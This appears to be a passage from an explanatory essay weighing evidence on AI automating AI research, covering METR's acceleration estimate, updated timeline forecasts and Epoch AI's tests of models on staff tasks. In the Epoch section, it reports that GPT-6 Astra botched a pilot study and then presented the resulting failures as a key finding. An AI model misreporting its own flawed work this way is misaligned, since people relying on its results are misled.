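The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

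Still, this is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company, and it counts against the idea that human bottlenecks have already cancelled out the gains. It is much weaker evidence about skills that are hard to score, because METR measured progress largely on tasks with clear answers. If Anthropic had become twice as fast at improving skills that are easy to score and no faster at anything else, the benchmark results would be much the same.

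### Forecasts that moved in November

The METR assessment immediately led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In the new update on November 10, all the forecasters said that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

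Their reasoning starts from METR's two main figures. If progress is twice as fast and 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
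|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well but aren't independent. Most depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so a mistake about one company could shift several of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues warn that employees may overstate their productivity, and they haven't worked out why their earlier model was so far off.

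*Research taste* is the skill of choosing which experiments to run, so it is part of the unscored work. Extending its recent growth in a straight line assumes that agents' judgement will keep improving, as premise 3 of the case for short timelines requires. In the typical run of the full model that matched the 1.7 speed-up, AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. That estimate comes from using the model to explain the speed-up, not from testing agents' taste directly.

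Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day, start from direct tests. They agree that AI will keep improving quickly and take the possibility of automated AI research seriously. But they point out that most tests of progress towards it use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. Their main evidence is the pair of agent-written papers that expert reviewers rejected in the shadow evaluations described earlier. Two papers can show that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing would take repeated tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run regularly with newer models.

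### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks that its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score is the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its output meets. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

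Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%. They may have met the easier requirements, so this score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to automation. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

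A gym could easily miss this kind of mistake, because the code ran and returned numbers, which the agent then misinterpreted.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have agents judge each other's research. The models did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

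The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are almost level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Fable averaged 82% on the staff tasks and Astra 65%. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot in how well they do this kind of work. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points within weeks while OpenAI's did not change. These results suggest that performance on work that is harder to score can improve very fast but doesn't automatically keep up with benchmark scores, so they fit neither argument neatly.

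The test is better evidence about research in general than about AI research. Epoch AI analyses the AI industry and doesn't train frontier models, and some of its tasks, such as graphic design, have little to do with machine learning. It is also only one organisation, with its own standards. But AI researchers also have to choose experiments, notice faulty set-ups and recognise the main finding, and the models were weak at all three.

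The models may still have been useful despite failing the employee standard. An output that meets 82% of the requirements may save an employee hours, even though somebody has to find and fix its problems. Epoch AI has already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The test therefore measures how close models are to replacing people on whole tasks, while METR's assessment concerns how much they speed people up, so both can be right about the same models.

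### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that programs can score a good part of AI research and that agents are becoming very good at that part. Owen and Bye conclude from InnovationEval that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. The two sides disagree about premise 3, that the agents' skill will extend to unscored work or that this work will stop mattering much.

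People who expect short timelines should change their minds if agents keep setting records on scored tasks through 2027 while experts keep rejecting their open-ended research. A second sign against short timelines would be a METR finding that the acceleration at Anthropic had levelled off even though Claude was leading a much larger share of the work. The bottleneck formula predicts this levelling off if the remaining work resists automation.

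People who expect long timelines should shorten them if an agent given only a broad topic can choose a question, decide how to measure success and produce a paper that experts on the topic accept. The agent would have to do this repeatedly, without people picking out its best attempts. They should also reconsider if progress on messy, unscored work keeps accelerating while agents remain poor at choosing questions, because then judgement wouldn't be much of a bottleneck.

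AI companies could test part of the disagreement. They could train one copy of a model on thousands of gym tasks, use the same amount of computation to train a second copy on other things, and have both propose research questions and plan experiments. Experts would then rate the plans without knowing which copy wrote each one. If the gym-trained copy did clearly better, that would show that at least some of the skill agents learn from metrics extends to the part of research that has no metrics.
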